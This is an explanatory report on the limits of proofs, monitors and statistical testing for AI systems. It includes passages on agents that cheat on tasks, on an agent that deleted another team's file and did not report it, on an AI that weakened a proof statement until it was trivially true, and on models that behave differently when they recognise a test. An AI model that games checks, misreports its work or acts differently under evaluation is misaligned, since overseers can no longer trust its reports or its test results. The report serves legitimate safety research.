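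The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 0.02 to every colour value in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which most people would hardly notice. That radius is too small to cover turning one pixel from black to white, which changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of about 1.73.

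The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will still answer "dog" after small changes to the photograph. Another photograph of the same cat usually differs far too much to be covered, although people would see that it shows the same animal.

### Proofs that use an explanation

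Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Researchers who know that algorithm may be able to prove something about the network's performance over all its inputs. Gross and colleagues tried this with single-layer transformers that find the largest number in a list, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

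Suppose each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists would prove its exact accuracy, but this is the longest possible proof and would take too long for larger tasks. A researcher may discover that the network's attention is highest on the largest number, which it then copies to the output. The researcher could then build a shorter proof by checking the attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and working out what follows for complete lists.

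The shorter proof gives only a lower limit on accuracy, because it must assume the worst case for every detail it leaves out. Shortening a proof therefore tends to weaken its conclusion. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that the conclusion weakens less when the proof uses a more faithful explanation of the network, so such explanations give both shorter proofs and tighter limits. The tightness of the limit can thus be used to grade an explanation, which is otherwise hard to do.

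Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. A trained network deviates from the algorithm it has learned in many small ways, with no pattern that a proof could use. For example, if 100 of these deviations can each shift the result by up to 0.01 in either direction, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, even though the total will usually be around 0.1 or less if the directions are random. The networks in this study also lacked several components of real language models, and the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with estimates of the typical case.

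### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing estimates of this kind, which it calls heuristic arguments. In a heuristic argument, researchers use what they know about a network's structure and treat the rest as random until somebody finds a reason not to. Unlike the conclusion of a correct proof, the conclusion of a heuristic argument may change when new information arrives.

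One important use of these estimates is to predict how often rare outputs occur. Suppose a network does something catastrophic on one input in a million, and its developers can run it only 10,000 times. They have about a 1% chance of seeing the catastrophe. But they may find that it requires two internal signals to be strong at once, and that each is strong on one input in 1,000. If they know of no connection between the signals, a heuristic argument multiplies the two probabilities and estimates one in a million. If they later discover that both signals respond to the same word, they must revise the estimate, perhaps to as much as one in 1,000. The calculation for the small grid had the same weakness.

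In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that methods that look inside a network estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. ARC hopes that a more general conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is true: whatever random sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate at least as well. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation that such an algorithm relies on could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the algorithm has to use it.

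So far the evidence comes from easy cases. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network without running it. For wide networks the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. But these networks have random parameters rather than trained ones, so they contain no learned algorithm. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, and the remaining step is to follow the network through training. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the plan to detect and correct misaligned behaviour in this way "an ambitious bet".

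### From pixels to honesty

The properties in this section are statements about numbers, such as "if every input stays in this range, this output stays below that one". People also want AI systems to have properties such as honesty, which nobody has expressed in this form.

Some laws require a chatbot to admit that it isn't human when a user asks, so the chatbot first has to recognise the question. For one group of problems in the 2026 competition, the designers trained a network with about 4,000 parameters to do this, and a similar one for medical questions. Another model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that every point in the box gets the correct label. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

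Even the 418 proofs establish little about honesty, mainly because a chatbot can recognise the question perfectly and still lie in its answer. The proofs also don't cover the much larger model that produces the 30 numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Some of the counterexamples may be points that no real sentence produces.

A specification of honesty would have to define, in terms of a network's inputs, outputs and internal values, what an answer asserts and what the network represents as true. Neither has an accepted definition. Related concepts, such as a user's "intention", are just as hard to define. Großmann points out that intention could mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. He also cites work that finds tension between honesty and helpfulness.

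Developers could train a second network to judge whether answers are honest, but a proof about the first network would then show only that the second network classifies the first one's answers as honest. ARC's estimates of catastrophic outputs have a similar limitation because they depend on a detector to identify those outputs.

Rules about a system's actions are easier to specify than rules about what its outputs must mean. For example, "Never send a file to an unapproved address" is precise, and if the software that sends the files can enforce it, engineers don't have to prove that the network will obey it.

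## What can be proved about the software around a model?

Engineers who can't prove how a learned component will behave can put it inside other software and prove properties of the whole system. The chess player with the move checker is an easy case, because a legal move is always available and the checker only has to judge one move at a time. In many other systems, an action that is harmless now can make an accident unavoidable a few steps later. The surrounding software then has to look ahead, which requires a model of the environment.

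### Shields

In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shielding for reinforcement learning agents. A shield is a program that designers compute from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. It allows the agent only actions that can't later lead to a violation of the specification.

Suppose an agent controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the water level must stay between 0 and 10 units. The level rises by 1 or 2 units a minute while the valve is open and falls by 1 or 2 while it is closed, depending on how much water people use. To avoid wearing out the valve, the agent must leave it alone for three minutes after each change.

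Opening the valve at level 5 looks harmless, since the level will be at most 9 two minutes later. But after three minutes it may be 11, and the agent will have had no chance to close the valve. Designers can find all such mistakes in advance:

1. List every combination of water level, valve position and time since the last change.
2. Cross out the combinations in which the level is above 10 or below 0.
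3. Cross out any combination in which every permitted action might lead to one already crossed out.
4. Repeat the third step until there is nothing more to cross out.

Every remaining combination has at least one action that is certain to lead to another remaining combination, however much water people use. The shield allows only such actions. After the three minutes, the agent may open the valve only at level 4 or below, and must open it at 0 or 1. It may close the valve only at level 6 or above, and must close it at 9 or 10. A tank that starts in one of the remaining combinations therefore always stays among them.

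As with the chess player, this hard guarantee holds while the agent keeps learning, for instance to pump water when electricity is cheap. It also holds during training, when an unshielded agent might have to cause an overflow to learn that overflows reduce its reward. Designers can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and have the shield replace any unsafe choice.

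The shield solves the problem of traps by giving the agent information it couldn't safely gather for itself. The designers must therefore know in advance how fast the water can rise and fall. If the level can rise by 3 units a minute, faster than they assumed, the shield will let the agent open the valve at level 4, and three minutes later the level may be 13. The designers don't need to model electricity prices or anything else that has no effect on the water level, which keeps the list of combinations short. This tank has 66, but ten connected tanks would have about 10¹⁸, too many to list one by one.

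### Fallback controllers

Since the 1990s, control engineers have used a related design in which a monitor switches between a sophisticated but unverified controller and a simple backup. The engineers prove a formula instead of listing every state.

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, with a distance d left. A neural network drives, and the backup controller only knows how to brake. Full braking reduces the speed by b every second, so the car can stop within v²/(2b). The monitor checks the network's proposals every t seconds, and the network can ask for an acceleration of at most a. Before the next check, the car can travel at most vt + at²/2 and reach a speed of v + at. It must still be able to stop after that, so the monitor accepts the proposal only if

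d ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b).

If the monitor rejects the proposal, the backup controller brakes. If the car has enough room to stop when one check happens, it will have enough at the next, whether the monitor accepts the proposal or not. By induction, a car that starts with enough room to stop never hits the obstacle.

At 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 5 and ten checks a second, the car needs 42.8 metres. With only one check a second, it would need 69.4 metres, and the monitor would take control from the network much more often. On a wet road b might be only 3, and braking from 20 metres per second would take about 67 metres, so the car could hit the obstacle even though the monitor worked exactly as the engineers had proved.

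The monitor also needs the value of d. If a second neural network estimates the distance from camera pictures, the proof assumes its estimates are accurate, and the engineers again depend on a learned component they haven't verified. The water tank avoids this problem because it has a gauge. The design also needs a safe backup action. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller has to be able to keep it flying.

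### Monitors for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends email or changes a booking. A monitor can check each call before it goes through. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on how to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour in such agents. They sorted most of them by when the check happens:

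| When the check happens | Studies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | 15 | The whole plan must exist, and most methods need a fixed workflow |
| During the task | 8 | The monitor can't check actions the agent hasn't chosen yet |
| After the task | 6 | It is too late to prevent harm |

The other nine studies had no particular moment of checking. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring during the task the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But its guarantees cover only a single step or a short horizon, whereas the shield on the water tank works indefinitely. The tank's designers could list everything that might happen to it, but nobody has such a list for an agent that can browse the web and write its own programs.

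A monitor that keeps records can enforce rules that depend on earlier events, for instance that users must log in before the agent reads their data. Making sure that the agent doesn't get stuck halfway through a task is much harder. Suppose an agent has to move a customer to a later flight. It cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, and then tries to pay for the new one with somebody else's voucher. The monitor correctly blocks the payment, but the customer now has no flight.

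Dantas and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. In one study of agents that carried out transactions for customers, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

The 5% figure comes from one study of one kind of agent, and Dantas and colleagues want others to replicate it. They give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest rating for certainty. When they repeated their literature search in September 2026, they found ten relevant studies they had missed.

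### The falling cost of proof

A monitor is a program that runs on top of other programs. An agent may be able to escape from its sandbox through a bug in a library that reads the files the agent opens. A proof about the monitor's rules is therefore much more useful if engineers can also prove properties of the surrounding code.

Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. The verified microkernel seL4, the core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed less proof per line of code. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

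Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) argued that language models were about to change this. Models often produce nonsense, but this does no harm in a proof, because a small, reliable checker rejects every invalid step and the model can try again. Later results support the prediction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean, a language for such proofs.

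Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives a striking example for ordinary software. Anthropic's researchers worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test has an entry point that passes the input to some part of a library. The researchers turned the tests into statements about every input under 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could never cover all of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

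EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of the 239 entry points, that the program finishes normally on every such input, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The core of the proof assistant Rocq checked every step.

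### What Anthropic and Theorem established

These hard guarantees about real code go well beyond what fuzzing could establish. According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory, a kind of bug that attackers often exploit. A program that can crash can't be proved crash-free, so wherever Claude had to fix such a bug first, the proof covers only the repaired version.

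A proof for one entry point also doesn't cover the whole library, since other functions may crash. And a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, a library might swap two account numbers in a bank statement and still satisfy the theorem if the original test didn't check for this.

The proofs also apply only to a restricted environment. The researchers compiled each library into a program for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, and modelled how Linux would run it. Each program has a single thread, contains all the library code it needs and uses a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover errors from several threads running at once, from libraries that load separately or from faulty hardware.

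Most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different standard C library, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement of this limitation and describes how much harder verification is in the usual setting. On RISC-V, with the simpler C library that Anthropic used, the function that compares two strings has 14 instructions. The version that glibc selects for Leip's x86 processor has 316, and the program calls it before its main function begins.

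Leip's team proved a security property for a complete program in this setting. The theorem specifies how every run ends if it reaches the main function, but it allows the program to crash during start-up. Someone told only that the program was "formally verified" would probably not expect the theorem to allow a crash. The theorem also assumes one model of processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference.

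Proofs can also cover more complex properties than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Among other things, they proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code. They are about 6.5 million lines long, but the part that people have to trust is the specifications and descriptions of the processor, which take up about 26,000 lines.

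### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove and about which model. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that a proof needs no human review, but the definitions, the model and the proof checker do. It adds that seL4 and CompCert had bugs even after extensive peer review. These bugs are compatible with the theorems about both systems, because a bug can violate a property that nobody proved or occur in a part that the proof assumed to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) gives an example in which fuzzing a verified data-compression program revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software the program needs to run.

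Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When a proof could take years, readers could assume that the property proved was not trivial. They can no longer safely assume this, because AI has made proofs easier to produce. Keles also doubts that every kind of software has a single standard of correctness. A database has fairly exact requirements, but a user interface depends partly on taste, so people can prove only some of its properties.

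Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe what happens when an AI writes the statement as well as the proof. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model restricted x to natural numbers without flagging it. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement was trivially true and the proof checker did not have an error to detect. A proof that an agent never leaks a file would be just as useless if it assumed that the agent had no files.

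An AI rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is trying to prove instead of reporting a bug. Asking another model to check the result helps only partly. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

The model of the program can be wrong too. ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, replaces a server's old vote when a new one arrives, but one AI-written model of it kept both votes. On a benchmark for writing such models, leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. Anthropic and Theorem avoid this mistake by proving statements about the compiled program itself, but they still need accurate models of the processor and of Linux.

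Some fields already have precise standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how AI agents write the proofs for a cryptographic library, while people concentrate on reviewing the main properties and the formal versions of published standards. Rules for AI agents, by contrast, usually start in ordinary language and have to be translated into a formal one, and Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck. If the translation is wrong, even a perfectly verified monitor will enforce the wrong rule. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language.

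Where no precise standard exists, engineers can compare a formal model with the real system. Python has no exact written definition, so in practice the program CPython defines what Python code does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before letting an agent prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The proofs cover every input to the Lean copies, but the evidence that the copies match CPython comes from review and from tests on a limited set of inputs.

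## How much assurance can testing give?

When tests like Andrews and Zhang's find no mismatch between a program and its formal copy, they provide evidence that mismatches are rare, and simple statistics can estimate how rare. The same statistics work for any system that people can run many times, even if nobody understands how it works.

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean result is unlikely. Testers therefore usually take as their upper limit the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

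(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the solution for large n is very close to

p = 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day on average, though the true number may be zero. Extra confidence is fairly cheap, since 99.9% confidence only raises the limit to 6.9/n. A single failure during the tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. But the only way to get a limit ten times lower is to run ten times as many tests:

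| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
| Fails less than once in a million uses | 3 million uses |
| Causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers | 275 million miles |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

The driving figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND that calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The same cars would need about 400 years to estimate their death rate to within 20%.

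*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, which may have to complete a ten-hour mission with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

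They also asked whether testers could save time by repairing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut that chance to about a quarter, so 23 repairs would reach the target. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

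Systems that testers can run much faster than real time are an exception. If a program receives one input a day in use but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to about 1.3 years. Chatbots benefit much more than aircraft because developers can run thousands of conversations at once, so three million tests may be practical. However, somebody or something has to judge every result, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program. If the judge notices only a fraction d of failures, the limit rises to 3/(dn), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the limit.

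### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely a system is to fail in the future, which developers can't read directly from an upper limit on its failure rate. If testers know very little about the system in advance, then after it runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

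A simple version starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m uses are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After n clean tests, the probability that the next n uses are all clean is almost exactly one half. A developer who releases a system cautiously, doubling its total use at each stage, therefore faces a roughly even chance of a first failure at each stage if none has occurred so far. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the next million uses are all clean is about 1%.

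The answer depends on the starting assumption. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to failure rates near zero, raises the 50% chance to about 71%. Testers who have independent reasons to expect very few faults, such as a proof about the design, can be much more optimistic. Without such reasons, they can't be confident about much more use than they have already seen.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

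In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get past this limit by collecting more information from each test. Testers normally record only whether a query produced a harmful answer, but Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to produce one. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate that a particular harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for the model to give it.

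They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If pₙ is the highest probability among n queries, then

−ln(−ln pₙ)

increases roughly in a straight line with ln n. In a made-up example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The straight line then implies that each tenfold increase in queries takes the square root of the probability. The forecast is about 3% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 18% for the riskiest of 100,000. The developers might see no harmful answers at all in their 1,000 tests and still learn that the system isn't ready for wide release.

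Jones and colleagues made such forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. In one set of experiments, 86% of their forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate can warn developers about many problems in advance, but they are not guarantees.

The method relies on the trend continuing beyond the data. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password, ordinary queries may not reveal this, however carefully the researchers measure their probabilities. ARC's estimates from a network's internals are meant to help with such cases, but so far they work only for much simpler networks. The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the ones in the sample.

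### Repeating a test and varying it

The n in the 3/n limit is the number of independent tests, and many tests of AI systems are not independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving 18 models simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four slightly different versions, and every model answered every version six times.

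The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole group right, with four tries at each of the four versions. The same five models averaged 86%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole groups, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

If all 16 tries had been independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% accuracy per try would have given a group score of about 70%. Its actual score is much higher because it usually gets a question either right every time or wrong every time, so repeating the same question adds little information. Different versions of a question behave much more like independent tests. The model had a 97.5% chance of getting one version right four times in a row, and multiplying four such chances gives about 90%, close to its actual group score.

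A pass on one wording is weak evidence that a model will pass a similar one. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries at that version, compared with 11 in 324 tries at the other three. Repeating one of the easier versions would not have revealed the problem.

The failure rates in this study don't describe ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. Choosing difficult questions is a good way to find faults, but the 3/n limit applies to ordinary use only if testers choose their cases at random from it. A perfect score may be too strict a standard for some purposes, since people answered only 90.8% of the original versions of the questions correctly.

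### How often do agents cheat?

Independence and choice of cases matter even more when the failure is misconduct. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

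These tests can distinguish an agent that rarely cheats from one that cheats half the time, but they can't show that cheating is extremely rare. For Claude Opus 5.5, the 4.1% estimate has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. If an agent behaves the same way every time it meets a scenario, repeated runs add no information, and even a perfect record on 25 randomly chosen scenarios would leave an upper limit of about 11% on its cheating rate. Showing with the same confidence that it would cheat in fewer than one scenario in 10,000 would take a perfect record on 30,000 different scenarios.

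A measured rate also depends on how carefully people look for cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes, though the figures are not directly comparable because the audits covered different models and counted different things. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

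Explicitly warning the models that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the share of runs in which they tried it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

### When the system keeps learning

The 3/n limit applies only to the system that was tested, so it no longer holds if the system learns something afterwards, unless somebody can show that the change was harmless. A company that updates its model every week and runs 10,000 tests on each version can never claim a limit below 3 in 10,000 for the current version from those tests alone. The 2015 plan for a baby AGI has the same problem, because its keepers would test a young system to decide whether to trust an older one.

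Testers can get a statistical guarantee for a system that keeps adapting by counting a whole period of learning as one trial. They start many identical copies, let each learn from its own experience for a year, and record whether it causes harm. If 300 independent copies finish the year without causing harm, in surroundings typical of real use, the chance that another copy will cause harm in its first year is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit holds even if the copies end up behaving quite differently from each other. But the tests take a year unless testers can simulate the surroundings accurately, and they don't cover the second year.

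### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a reliable margin of error to the output of any predictor, even a neural network that nobody understands. Suppose a program predicts how long a delivery drone's battery will last. Engineers record the program's errors on 99 flights that were not used to train it and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They use the 95th error as the margin for the next flight.

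If the next flight is the same kind of flight as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and so within the margin. In general, for n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the engineers use the error at position

(n + 1)(1 − α),

rounded up. The guarantee doesn't require the program to be accurate, because an inaccurate program simply gets a wider margin.

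The assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases doesn't affect their probability. Even when this holds, the 95% is an average over all flights. If 5% of flights are in storms, the margin could be too small on all of those and large enough on the rest. Very low error rates also require as much data as they do in ordinary tests. A useful margin with a one-in-a-million error rate needs at least 999,999 past cases.

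The guarantee fails if conditions change, for instance when winter arrives and batteries drain faster. If the engineers know how much more or less common each temperature will become, they can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the cold flights in their records. This works only if the records contain some cold flights and a battery at a given temperature behaves as it did before.

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès found a method that works without any assumption about how conditions change. After each flight, the program makes its margin slightly wider if the last one was too small, and slightly narrower otherwise. Let err be the share of flights so far on which the margin was too small. If α₁ is the error rate the program starts with and γ is the size of each adjustment, then after T flights

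|err − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α and α₁ at 5% and γ at 0.01, the error rate after 10,000 flights is certain to be within one percentage point of 5% for any sequence of weather, even one that an enemy chooses. This is a hard guarantee for a system that adapts and makes mistakes in an unknown environment, so it contradicts the literal 2015 claim.

The bound guarantees very little about safety. It only keeps the share of errors close to 5%, so the errors may all fall on the most dangerous days, and any of them could be a crash. The program can also meet its target by sometimes giving a margin so wide that it covers every possible battery life, which is useless to the person planning the flight. And it has to find out after each flight whether the margin was large enough.

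### Bounds for a declared shift

Engineers who can limit how much conditions will change may be able to limit the extra risk as well. Suppose the risk of running out of power changes by at most L for each degree of temperature. Let ρ be the smallest average number of degrees by which the test temperatures would have to move to match the temperatures in use. Then

risk in use ≤ risk in tests + ρL.

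If the risk in tests is 1%, L is half a percentage point per degree and ρ is 4 degrees, the risk in use is at most 3%. The bound covers every shift of that size, so the engineers don't need to know which one will happen, but they must assume that only temperature changes.

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this bound checkable by calculating L from how quickly a network's output can change with its input, which verifiers can bound, and how quickly the loss changes with the output. This would let engineers get L without studying the environment.

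However, the proof has a gap, because the right answer may also change with the input. For example, a program might always predict that there is no ice on the drone's wings. Its output never changes, so L = 0, and the formula implies that a shift of any size adds no risk. The program is never wrong when the engineers test it in summer, but in winter it is wrong whenever there is ice. The bound therefore fails even though the relation between temperature and ice is the same in both seasons, as Gokavarapu and colleagues require.

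Repairing the bound requires a limit, L, on how quickly the actual risk changes with conditions, which depends on the world as well as on the network. Liaw and Plaut needed the same kind of knowledge for their cautious drone. A declared shift can therefore support a guarantee, but engineers have to get L from physics, past data or an assumption about the environment.

### Systems that recognise tests

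Conditions of use can differ from the tests for reasons unrelated to testing, but a capable AI system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this case. It proves that if two systems with different aims act identically in every situation the evaluators can create, but differently in some others, then no test of their behaviour in the evaluators' situations can distinguish them, even with unlimited repetition.

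Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a bridge over lava. In the tests, the bridge always has blue guardrails, but in use they are present only half the time. One agent always crosses carefully. Another is careful when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. Over 100,000 attempts in each condition, their failure rates were:

| Agent | In tests | In use |
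|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

By the 3/n rule, 100,000 clean tests would imply a failure rate below 0.003%. More tests with guardrails would lower this bound without making the second agent safer. The evaluators need a different kind of test, and a single bridge without guardrails might expose the problem. Agarwal's hidden-threshold example is less troubling in this respect, because testers can always narrow the gap there with more tests of the same kind.

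Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility theorem. It assumes that two such systems exist, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. Whether ordinary training produces them is a separate question. To show that a language model can at least learn to behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. On new questions with the same instructions, it chose the intended label every time.

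The model's behaviour depended on the exact wording, though. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions in 2,880 test cases, the model printed a valid label in only a third of them. It printed the label for real use once, although half the reworded instructions described real use. An evaluator who tried different wordings would have noticed that something was wrong but would almost never have seen the hidden behaviour.

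More capable models may pick up subtler clues, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes showed signs of being aware of a grader that nobody had mentioned. This awareness weakens the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when nobody is grading it. The problem affects Jones and colleagues' forecasts as much as it affects ordinary pass rates.

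Evaluators can respond by making tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this helps. Let I be the amount of information that everything the agent observes gives it about whether it is in a test, measured with natural logarithms. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most

√(2I).

If the agent's only clue is right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, I is about 0.0002 and the difference is at most two percentage points, so an agent that never misbehaves in such tests misbehaves in at most 2% of comparable situations in use. For a limit of one in a million, the clue would have to be right no more than 50.00005% of the time. Confirming that would take an enormous number of trials, and the most serious opportunities for harm are the hardest to imitate convincingly.

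## How are proofs, bounds and tests combined in a decision to deploy?

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system may have a proof about one component, a failure rate from tests, and reasons to think the system is too weak to do much damage. A safety case combines such evidence into one structured argument. It starts with a top claim, for example that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its first year of use. The top claim follows from several sub-claims, each resting on evidence or further sub-claims. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if correct.

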